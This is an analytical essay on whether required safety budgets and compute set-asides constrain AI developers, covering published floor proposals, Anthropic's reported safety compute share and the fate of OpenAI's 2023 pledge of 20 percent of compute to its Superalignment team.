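# Do Required Safety Budgets and Compute Set-Asides Constrain AI Developers?

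## What is a safety set-aside, and what does it mean for one to bind?

A safety set-aside is a stated amount or share of money, staff time or computing power that an AI developer reserves for safety work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised one in 2023, and some researchers want governments to require one from every company that trains the most capable models. Bank regulators have long imposed a similar rule, making banks hold a fraction of their deposits in reserve, and some laws require firms to spend a fixed share of revenue or profit on a specified purpose. Whether such a rule changes what a firm does or mostly reassures outsiders depends on much more than the percentage.

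Most of the recent AI proposals concern compute, the computing capacity of AI chips. A developer has a limited amount and needs it to train new models, run experiments, test models for dangerous behaviour and answer customers' requests. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is better suited to regulation than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, because chips are physical objects that a regulator can detect, count and withhold. Their argument concerns how much compute a developer has, but a set-aside is a rule about how the developer uses it, which is harder to establish.

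### The forms it can take

A safety set-aside can be a share of a developer's research budget or of its compute. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A budget share covers salaries as well as chips, so a developer could meet it largely by hiring. A compute share is narrower. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a legal minimum of, for example, 25 percent of a company's compute for safety research.

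A developer can also set aside a fixed amount, but because compute grows so fast, that amount can soon become a much smaller share of the total. By Gan's account, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion in the same quarter a year later. A sum equal to 20 percent of the first figure is 5 percent of the second. Although OpenAI stated its pledge as a percentage, it was closer to a fixed amount, since it promised 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by the day of the announcement.

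A reserve against later harm is money or chips that the developer holds back and uses only if something goes wrong, for instance to compensate victims or to investigate a model that has misbehaved. Until then, the reserve produces no safety research, but it ties up resources the developer would rather use.

Any of these can be designed to take effect only when a certain condition is met. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), proposes that developers promise to devote a quarter of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of model ability. The strongest public model scores 169, according to the post. Such a promise requires no compute from developers today, which is part of its appeal but also a reason to ask what will make them keep it once models reach the threshold.

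A developer can withdraw its own safety pledge, but it cannot withdraw a legal mandate that requires the same amount. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact of 308 words, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the newspaper that it was "no substitute for hard law". Gan points out that the accord also sets aside no compute for safety research. Legal mandates are harder to withdraw than pledges, but governments do withdraw them. The Los Angeles Times also reports that the Trump administration cancelled earlier requirements that developers share safety test results with the federal government.

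One proposal falls between a voluntary set-aside and a required one. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, recommend that developers publish how they divide their compute through a channel where misreporting carries penalties, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 covers and later in financial disclosures. A developer could still choose its own share and would face penalties only for lying about it.

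### When a floor binds

A rule that requires a minimum share for safety sets a floor. The floor is binding if it makes the developer do something it would not otherwise have done. To bind, the floor must be higher than the baseline, which is what the developer would have spent on safety without the rule.

Gan's accounting makes this exact. Let x be the share of compute that goes to capability research (work that makes models more able), s the share that goes to safety, and i the share that goes to external inference, which means running existing models to serve outside customers. Then

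x + s + i = 1

and every unit that moves into safety has to come out of capability research or away from customers. (Real fleets also have idle chips, which the equation ignores.) In Gan's model a regulator picks the split and the developer has no aims of its own, so there is no baseline in the sense needed here. Suppose instead that the developer chooses. It will shift compute around until the last unit is worth the same to it in all three uses, because if safety were worth more at the margin it would already be doing more of it. Call the safety share it ends up with s0. This will usually be above zero, since customers dislike models that misbehave and many of the people who build them worry about worse.

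If a floor f is no higher than s0, the developer already complies and the floor does not bind. If f is higher, the floor binds, and the developer must move f − s0 into safety work from uses it values more. The value it gives up on the last unit moved, minus that unit's value to it as safety work, is what economists call the floor's shadow price. The shadow price is zero when the floor does not bind.

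The forgone value need not be revenue. Gan infers from Anthropic's registration statement, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, that Anthropic probably keeps chips for research even though its customers would buy more inference than it sells. If so, a unit of research compute is worth more to the company than the sales it displaces, partly because research helps it stay ahead of rivals.

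The cost to the developer also rises faster than the floor. The first unit above the baseline costs almost nothing, because the developer was nearly indifferent about setting it aside, and each further unit costs more. If the marginal cost rises at a constant rate, the total cost grows with the square of the floor's distance above the baseline. With a baseline of 6 percent, a floor of 25 percent would then cost the developer about 23 times as much as a floor of 10 percent.

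Whether a safety set-aside binds depends on what it is a percentage of. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research compute for safety in one sample week of July 2026. Gan assumes that customers use 45 percent of a typical leading developer's compute. If such a developer spent 6 percent of the remaining 55 percent on safety, safety would get 3.3 percent of its total compute. A 5 percent floor would therefore bind if it applied to all compute, but not if it applied only to research compute.

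A floor can bind without slowing capability research. If the rule fixes only the safety allocation, s, the developer can take the extra units from whichever other use it values less at the margin, which may be serving customers. Gan's scenario is an 18-month run-up to AI that outperforms top human experts. In it, each percentage point taken from capability research delays the finish by about three days, while taking the point from serving customers causes no delay.

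### An example with 100 units

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for capability research, 6 for safety research and 44 to serve customers. Of those 44, it uses 4 to run classifiers that check customers' conversations for misuse. Running the classifiers is safety work by any sensible definition, but if the rule covers only research, the baseline is 6. Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure also lists safeguard classifiers separately, and also at 4 percent.

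A floor of 5 changes nothing.

A floor of 25 raises the developer's reported safety compute by 19 units, but 10 of those are existing capability research that it can plausibly describe as safety. Relabeling them brings the reported total to 16 without reassigning any chips. The developer then takes the remaining 9 units from other work, with 2 coming from the misuse classifiers and 7 from capability research.

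| Use of compute | Before | After, as reported | After, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50 | 33 | 43 |
| Safety research (counts toward the floor) | 6 | 25 | 15 |
| Misuse classifiers (do not count) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Serving customers | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Safety work of both kinds has risen from 10 units to 17. This true gain of 7 is a little over a third of the apparent gain of 19. It equals the floor minus the baseline, the relabelled units, and the cuts elsewhere (25 − 6 − 10 − 2 = 7). Any floor up to 16 would therefore add no more safety work at this developer than a floor of 5, because the developer can meet it by relabelling alone.

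### Four ways to fail

The simplest failure is a floor set below the baseline. A legislature can easily make this mistake if it does not know what developers already spend.

Relabelling means counting as safety some work that the developer would have done anyway under another name. It accounts for the largest loss in the example. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and Dean and Larsen warn that misclassification can happen without explicit deception. Developers still have a strong incentive to relabel, because if marginal cost rises evenly, relabelling 10 of the 19 units saves them more than three quarters of the cost of honest compliance.

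Offset means cutting safety work that does not count under the rule to free resources for work that does. The 2 units taken from the misuse classifiers are an offset. Strict definitions of safety work make it harder to relabel capability research as safety, but they also leave more real safety work outside the count, where a developer can cut it without breaking the rule. Dean and Larsen, for example, would class any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, even when it also improves safety. Soni reports that Anthropic counted work that served both aims equally as capability work in its 6 percent figure. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic cautions that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, so a developer under a compute floor might also pay for the chips by hiring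 fewer safety researchers.

Reversal means withdrawing, waiving or reinterpreting a set-aside after announcing it. The table does not show reversal because it happens over time. If the developer above drops a four-year set-aside after the first year, its 7 extra units a year add up to 7 unit-years of safety work instead of 28. Some commitments allow for reversal from the start. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 safety framework as allowing the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Those requirements are safeguards, not shares of compute, but a set-aside could include the same clause.

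### Commitments and signals

People who defend set-asides tend to value them either as commitments, which restrict what the developer can choose later, or as signals, from which outsiders can learn about the developer. A set-aside can be one without being the other. A signal is informative because a less careful company would have to give up too much to copy it.

A developer that publicly and irrevocably gives a large block of compute to an outside safety nonprofit both restricts itself and signals that it is careful. A legal minimum that covers every developer restricts them all, but compliance doesn't help outsiders tell which ones are careful. A company that spends heavily on safety this year, in view of independent auditors, but promises nothing about next year sends a signal without restricting its future choices. A press release that names a percentage but no date, measurement method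 or penalty is neither a commitment nor a signal, since the most careless developer could publish the same one.

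## What floors have been proposed, and how do they compare with what developers do now?

The best-known proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who want a third of AI research and development budgets spent on safety and ethical use. They first called on large technology companies and public funders to do this in October 2023, and repeated the call in *Science* in 2024, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They wanted the money to go to unsolved technical problems, such as how people can oversee systems more capable than themselves, and to better tests for dangerous abilities. They described a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, but did not derive it from an estimate of what the problems would cost to solve.

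The category is broad because it includes "ethical use". A company with consumer products already works on privacy, bias and offensive output, and could count much of that work toward the one-third minimum.

### Floors on compute

The AI Futures Project published its plan in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. The plan would set two floors, requiring developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute for external inference and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results and code they publish, with limited exceptions. Developers could meet the safety floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research.

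Much of the slowdown in this plan would come from the inference floor. According to the AI Futures Project, either floor would slow capability research by itself if a government set it high enough. The group combines the two so that companies can keep earning revenue while safety research grows. An inference floor of 100 percent would amount to a pause, since any chips a developer did not use to serve customers would have to sit idle. The group suggests such a pause as a stopgap if the government needs to act before it can check anything more complicated.

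The group would start the safety floor at around 5 percent rather than 25 percent, a level it considers acceptable even if developers in effect used all of it for capabilities. Regulators would then adjust the publication rules until the compute produced safety results without much capability progress, and only then raise the floor. Separately, the group recommends that government and companies begin piloting a safety minimum of roughly 5 to 20 percent.

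The group is confident only that the full floors should be in place by about the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some members think aggressive restrictions would clearly be good already, while others expect their effect to be neutral or slightly positive. The group describes all of this as tentative, the product of most of a week's brainstorming. It offers 70 and 25 as examples, so neither number should be treated as an estimate of the right amount.

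By November, two members of the same organisation, Dean and Larsen, had moved away from a safety floor. They propose capping the share of compute that goes to capability research, at 15 percent in their main estimate, and letting developers choose among the remaining uses. In their illustration, which uses invented figures, capability research falls from 64 percent of a developer's compute to 19 percent, research without capability benefits rises from 4 percent to 11, and serving customers rises from 19 percent to 51. The illustration shows how a cap differs from a floor, because the developer gives up 45 percentage points of capability research and safety research gains 7.

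IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes defining which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and giving companies incentives to move compute and staff to other work once they cross a threshold. That work could include deploying existing models more widely, so a company could respond fully to the incentive without doing any more safety research.

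### Why a developer might spend too little

The economic case for a safety floor is that a developer pays the whole cost of its safety research but receives only part of the benefit. If it finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, rival developers can adopt the method, and people who have never bought an AI product are a little safer. Economists expect firms to underspend on research whose benefits spread this way, which is why governments fund basic science.

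A small model gives a sense of the sizes involved. Let B(s) be the total benefit to everyone from an amount s of safety compute, and let q be the fraction of that benefit the developer keeps. Let c be the value of a unit of compute in its best other use, held constant for simplicity. The developer stops adding safety compute at its baseline, s0, where

q × B′(s0) = c

Counting everyone's benefit, the best amount is s\*, where

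B′(s\*) = c

Suppose each doubling of safety compute adds the same benefit. Then B′(s) is proportional to 1/s, and the two conditions give

s\* = s0 / q

By this formula, a developer that spends 6 percent of its research compute on safety and keeps a quarter of the benefit ought to spend 24 percent. If it keeps only 18 percent of the benefit, it ought to spend a third. If displaced work becomes more valuable as safety takes more compute, as the previous section assumed, s\* is lower than this. Nobody has measured q, the share of the benefit a developer keeps, for safety research, so the formula cannot establish that a third or a quarter is right. But someone who defends either number can use it to make a more specific claim about q.

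A good objection to the argument is that developers don't capture all the benefits of their capability research either. The AI Futures Project itself says that much of China's AI progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that American companies discovered. It estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. If a developer captured the same fraction of the benefits from safety and capability research, it would divide its research compute between them correctly, but would do too little of both compared with serving customers.

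Underspending on research in general justifies a floor for safety in particular only if safety research spills over to others more than capability research does, or if the capabilities that spill over do harm. People who propose floors mostly believe the second, and I think their case rests more on that belief than on textbook economics. When a competitor gets a faster model, its customers benefit, but proponents of floors think everyone also has less time to prepare for more dangerous systems.

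The underspending is also likely to be uneven. A developer keeps much of the benefit of making a model follow instructions reliably, because customers will pay for it, but far less of the benefit of studying how a much more capable future model might escape human control. If a floor counts both kinds of work equally, the developer has an incentive to meet it with the kind it already has good commercial reasons to do.

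### What laws and agreements require instead

The main AI laws in the United States and Europe require developers to do certain safety work but don't specify what share of their money or compute they must devote to it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

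The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the largest risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The closest thing to a set-aside is in the voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories agree to give the people responsible for managing these risks appropriate resources, including computing resources, but the code does not specify an amount.

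These laws create a loose minimum, since a developer cannot run a required test without using some compute. But the minimum depends on how demanding the test is, and a developer that finds a more efficient way to run it can use less. A legislature may want that, since there is little reason to penalise a company for doing an equally good evaluation with half the compute. But tests and reports cover known risks in existing models, while much of the work Bengio and his colleagues had in mind concerns methods nobody has invented yet. A law can't easily require a discovery, so people who want more of that research tend to ask for a minimum input, such as money or compute.

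SB 53 offers one way to make a compute share enforceable. If a developer wrote a percentage into its framework, California could fine it for not complying. But the developer would have to choose to include the number, and could later revise the framework.

The White House Accord of September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditing but, as Gan observed, reserves no compute for safety. No bill or company pledge from late 2026 appears to set a minimum either. The floors above remain proposals, and the most recent detailed proposal, from Dean and Larsen, would limit capability research without setting a minimum for safety.

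### What developers spend now

Anthropic appears to be the only leading developer to have published a recent figure for its safety compute. That figure, the 6 percent of research compute cited in the previous section, comes from the company's September 2026 report, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published anything comparable.

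The figure covers 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Anthropic counted research on alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside models) and evaluation.

A week is a short time to measure. If a developer started a large training run that week, it would report a lower safety share even if its safety teams used as many chips as before. Without figures for several weeks, or at least a range, it is hard to tell whether 6 percent is typical of Anthropic.

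The company also reported a 12 percent share for research that AI agents carried out. This is a share of a smaller pool, so it should not be added to the 6 percent. If that pool is part of total research compute, it made up at most half of that compute, because 12 percent of anything larger would exceed the 6 percent total.

The gap between the two figures matters for setting a floor because a company's average safety share can rise simply because agents use more of its compute. Suppose agents used a fifth of Anthropic's research compute in July. The other four fifths must then have had a safety share of 4.5 percent for the average to be 6 percent. If agents later used half of the research compute and neither safety share changed, the average would rise to a little over 8 percent. A floor of 8 percent would then stop binding, even though the company had made no decision to favour safety.

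Anthropic calls its figures conservative because they leave out mixed work. Infobae reports that the company also cautions that safety research may need less compute than training a leading model. A low share of chips is therefore consistent with either a substantial research effort or a small one.

It is unclear how much of the company's monitoring the 6 percent includes. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. One monitoring system checks each action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system reviews records afterwards and, Business Today reports, sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. Both systems use compute to make harm less likely. If a rule counted this as safety compute, the baseline could be noticeably higher,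 and it would rise as the company used more agents.

Some precautions take no compute. Anthropic's registration statement, filed on 26 October, shows that it delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The delay may have cost Anthropic more than many research projects would, but it would not count toward a safety share.

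Nobody outside Anthropic has yet confirmed the figures. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor metrics like these. It also expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down, which suggests that its baseline depends partly on what competitors do. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly interprets the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will bring in the evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

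### From research compute to all compute

The 6 percent is a share of research compute, while the AI Futures Project's floors apply to all compute. Anthropic's registration statement allows a rough conversion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion of that, or at most 27 percent, and free access to Claude cost an estimated $640 million at most. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about 66 percent, for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

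If research uses 66 percent of a developer's compute and 6 percent of that goes to safety, safety gets 4 percent of the total. If free access used almost nothing, the research share rises to 73 percent and the safety share to 4.4 percent. Both estimates are somewhat above the 3.3 percent implied by Gan's assumption that customers use 45 percent of a typical developer's compute. They amount to between $350 million and $400 million of safety compute in half a year.

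This estimate is crude because it applies a share from one week in July to accounts that end in June, and it treats a dollar of chips as equivalent wherever the company uses it. The accounts also group staff's ordinary office use of Claude with research. I trust the result to within a percentage point or two, which is enough to compare it with a floor of 25 percent but not really with a floor of 5 percent.

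The same accounts show how much the baseline could move. A year earlier, serving customers took up to 44 percent of a much smaller compute bill, and research took at least 51 percent. If safety was also 6 percent of research then, it would have been about 3 percent of all compute. Safety's share of total compute can therefore rise by a percentage point with no change in its share of research, because research compute has grown faster than the compute used to serve customers.

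Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it does not disclose how it decides the split. As far as outsiders can tell, the 6 percent is what safety teams ended up using, rather than an amount set aside for them. In a shared pool, safety projects compete with all other projects for chips, and their share can fall without breaking any rule if the developer has not committed to a minimum.

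In an earlier draft of the registration statement, which Reuters reviewed, the company did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company described the returns on safety investment as unclear in the draft, and warned investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. If the underspending argument is right, we would expect low safety spending under roughly these conditions. However, an honest company would have to disclose them to investors no matter how much it spent on safety.

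Only broader figures are available for other developers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, around $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on running models for users. Research was therefore about 71 percent of the total, close to Anthropic's share in 2026. The estimate doesn't list safety separately, so it helps convert a share of research compute into a share of total compute but doesn't show how much OpenAI already spends on safety.

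Publication counts are another indirect measure, but I don't think we can use them to estimate, even roughly, what share of its compute a developer spends on safety. Bengio and his colleagues cited an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. That figure covers the whole field, including universities, and companies keep many of their results private. A paper that took one researcher a month also counts the same as one that took thousands of chips.

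### The proposals beside the baseline

The table puts each proposal next to the closest figure for Anthropic. The denominators differ, so readers should compare within each row, not down the columns.

| Proposal | Share of what | Proposed level | Closest Anthropic figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third for safety and ethical use | Research budget, in money | At least 33% | 6% of research compute; no figure in money |
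| Published safety research, starting level | All compute | About 5% | About 4%, not all of it published |
| Published safety research, pilot | All compute | 5–20% | About 4%, not all of it published |
| Published safety research, full level | All compute | At least 25% | About 4%, not all of it published |
| External inference | All compute | At least 70% | At most 27%, or 34% with free users |
| Safety compute once models score 205 on Epoch's index | All compute | 25% | About 4% |
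| Cap on capability research | All compute | At most 15% | Roughly 60–70% |

The floors of a quarter and a third are far above the baseline on any reasonable reading. They are also closer to each other than they look, because the quarter applies to all compute and the third applies only to research compute. Anthropic uses two thirds of its compute for research, so a third of its research compute would be 22 percent of all its compute, and a quarter of all its compute would be 38 percent of its research compute. For a company with that split, the AI Futures Project's 25 percent is the more demanding floor.

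A share of the budget is harder to compare, because it includes salaries. Suppose a developer spends a fifth of its research budget on salaries and the rest on compute. If 15 percent of the payroll and 6 percent of the compute go to safety, then safety gets 7.8 percent of the whole budget. The developer could in principle reach one third by hiring alone, but it would have to nearly triple its research payroll and assign every new employee to safety, and it would probably have trouble finding enough people. At today's ratio of chips to people, a floor of one third of the budget would in practice force a developer to move a good deal of compute to safety as well.

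The external inference floor would require a bigger change from Anthropic than any of the safety floors would. Even if free users count as customers, the company would have to double the share of its compute that it uses to serve customers. It would be able to sell some of the added capacity, since it says that demand exceeds its available compute. It is less certain that customers would want twice as much near current prices, particularly if new models arrived more slowly.

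### What the larger floors would cost

At Anthropic's first-half spending, 25 percent of compute comes to about $2.2 billion, so the company would have had to move roughly $1.9 billion of compute into safety over six months. Taking all of that from paying customers could have caused a severe loss, because each dollar of compute that served customers brought in about $6.80 in revenue on average. The company would have cut its least valuable sales first, so the loss per dollar would have been lower than that average. Taking the compute from research would not have reduced revenue at first, but it might have left the company with a weaker model to sell a year later.

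A developer could also buy more compute for safety without cutting its existing work. To reach 25 percent that way, Anthropic would have needed around $2.5 billion of additional safety compute in the half-year, which accounts for each new chip also raising the total on which the floor is calculated. It could afford that, since it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures from the registration statement in thezvi.

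Chips are harder to get than money. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Tom's Hardware reports that the short-term compute it rents when demand exceeds supply usually costs more per unit. If a floor took effect next month, developers would mostly meet it by taking compute from other work. With two years' notice, they would mostly order more chips, though if they all ordered at once, they would be bidding against each other for the same supply.

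A government that sets a minimum percentage also has to choose how much notice to give. Long notice lets developers add safety research without giving up much else, which helps if the aim is more safety research but defeats much of the purpose if the aim is to slow capability research.

### Where a 5 percent floor might bind

The starting floor of 5 percent is harder to judge. Anthropic's estimated share is 4 percent, but the gap is well within the error of the estimate. To close it, Anthropic would have to raise safety from 6 percent of its research compute to about 7.5 percent, though it might not have to reallocate any chips. Its 6 percent excludes work that serves safety and capability equally. The AI Futures Project would avoid having to separate the two, and would have auditors check mainly that the developer has published the work. Anthropic could therefore meet the floor by publishing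 a modest amount of this mixed research.

The duty to publish applies to the whole 5 percent, not only to the last percentage point. Anthropic has not said how much of its safety compute produces results and code that it releases. Some safety research uses unreleased models or reveals how the company trains them, so a developer has reason to keep it private. If only half of Anthropic's present safety compute went to work it was willing to publish, it would be at 2 percent and would need another 3 percentage points. It could release work that it now keeps secret, or run new projects chosen partly because they reveal nothing sensitive.

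Neither option necessarily increases the total amount of safety research. Releasing existing work would still help other developers, which is the kind of benefit a company has least reason to provide, according to the underspending argument. New projects might help less, since the AI Futures Project accepts that too much openness could push researchers away from the production models that matter most.

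Publication also lowers the fraction of the benefit that the developer keeps (q in the earlier formula). A company that must share a safety technique with its rivals has less commercial reason to develop it, so a publication requirement could reduce the safety research that developers would do without a floor. A 5 percent floor could then bind a developer that had voluntarily spent 5 percent before the rule.

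## What became of OpenAI's 20 percent pledge?

No law has yet required a developer to set aside compute for safety, so the best evidence of how a set-aside works inside a company comes from a voluntary one. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years.

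OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in its 2023 announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*. In the opening summary, the company introduced the team and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its main bet in basic research and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

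Anyone who read only the summary would have thought the compute was for the new team. The longer passage could also cover other teams, but only if they were working on the same problem. OpenAI also said the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation and bias.

Leike wrote on Twitter at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). He also said most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one. Some of the promised compute would therefore have replaced compute those researchers were already using. OpenAI did not say how much.

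### What the team received

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had merged them into its broader research arm.

Days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Kahn relied on about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They told him that the team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter. Between revisions, researchers could ask for extra chips, but executives routinely refused this team's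 requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

Leike supported part of this account under his own name. After resigning, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" over the previous few months, but he did not give a percentage.

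Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage dated from the start. The five sources' account implies that the pledge had some force while a powerful executive backed it. It may never have had any if the shortage was just as bad from the beginning.

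In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, cited four unnamed people who had worked on or closely with the team and said it received 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. One unnamed researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Team members believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. The magazine also reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

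Tech Brew and other outlets repeated the 1 to 2 percent figure, but it still comes only from those four people. Some of them may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may have fewer than ten separate sources between them. The reports are consistent with each other and with Leike's public statements, and the team probably got far less than it expected. The exact percentage is less certain, particularly as nobody has said whether it counts chips or computing power. A team with 2 percent of a company's chips would have only about 0.7 percent of its computing power if each of those chips did a third of the work of the newer chips everyone else used.

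### How the promise changed

On the day Kahn's story appeared, OpenAI (2024) published a safety update for a summit in Seoul. The company wrote that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI" and listed ten practices, including testing models before release, monitoring for abuse, protecting children and safeguarding elections. The update did not include the share of compute used for any of them.

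In a letter dated 22 July 2024, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the 20 percent commitment and what steps it was taking (U.S. Senate, 2024). If it would not honour the commitment, they asked for the actual percentage.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company continued to uphold the commitment. He described it as a commitment to dedicate at least 20 percent of the computing resources OpenAI "had secured" to AI safety over several years, and wrote that it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team. He did not say how much compute had gone to safety work so far.

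Altman posted a shorter version on social media the next day, and Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces it. He wrote that OpenAI would devote "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company, as it had said the previous July.

| Version | Share of what | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, summary | Compute secured by July 2023 | Not stated for the compute | The new team's effort |
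| Announcement, main text | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years | Superintelligence alignment, by several teams |
| Kwon's letter | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | Several years | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety across the company |

The original announcement gives some support to Kwon's claim that the compute was not only for one team. But he also widened the purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general, which the announcement does not support. The wider purpose includes the work on current models that OpenAI had described in 2023 as separate.

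Altman's version counts all safety work, which makes it easier to meet. But it also leaves out the restriction to compute secured by July 2023, so it could mean a fifth of everything OpenAI owns or rents today, which would be much harder. Some press reports left out the same restriction. The South China Morning Post had reported the original pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) summarised Kwon's letter as promising 20 percent of the company's computing resources, without the words "had secured". Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* changed "at least 20%" to "up to 20%", which would make the minimum a maximum.

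### Twenty percent of what?

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

The differences are large because OpenAI was growing so fast. Suppose it had 100 units of capacity when it made the pledge, and that its capacity then tripled every year, which is Epoch AI's growth figure for 2023 to 2025. A unit-year is one unit running for a year. The percentages below are hypothetical shares of each year's capacity, not estimates of what OpenAI spent.

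| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total unit-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's whole capacity, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 20 units in total, 17 of them in year 4 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 20% of current capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

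The most demanding reading requires 40 times as much compute as the least demanding one. If "compute we've secured" meant chips, the most natural reading is probably that OpenAI would devote a fifth of them to alignment for four years, or 80 unit-years. That is only 2 percent of the company's total capacity over the period. Even the delayed schedule takes less than 1 percent of capacity by the final year, though it sounds much more demanding.

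The reported 1 to 2 percent is below both even schedules for the first year, the only year in which the team existed. The gap is smaller if capacity grew smoothly through that year instead of jumping at the end, because five units would then have been about 2.7 percent of average capacity and 20 units about 11 percent. Only the delayed schedule is consistent with what the sources describe.

If OpenAI had kept the team at 1 to 2 percent of its growing capacity for all four years, the team would have received 40 to 80 unit-years, at least twice what the least demanding reading of the pledge requires. So the low share in 2023 and 2024 does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise, which runs until July 2027. Disbanding the team, however, made it much harder to tell whether OpenAI ever delivered the compute.

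### What the pledge left out

On paper, OpenAI's pledge was for 20 percent of a fixed amount of compute, but the company doesn't appear to have published that amount or said whether it included chips ordered but not yet received. OpenAI also set no schedule, so executives could turn down a request in any quarter and still say the compute would come later. The company didn't define which work would count toward the pledge, either.

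The team controlled none of the compute and had to compete for chips like everyone else, which is why losing Sutskever mattered so much. A reserved cluster that Leike could assign without asking an executive would have protected the team better than the percentage pledge did.

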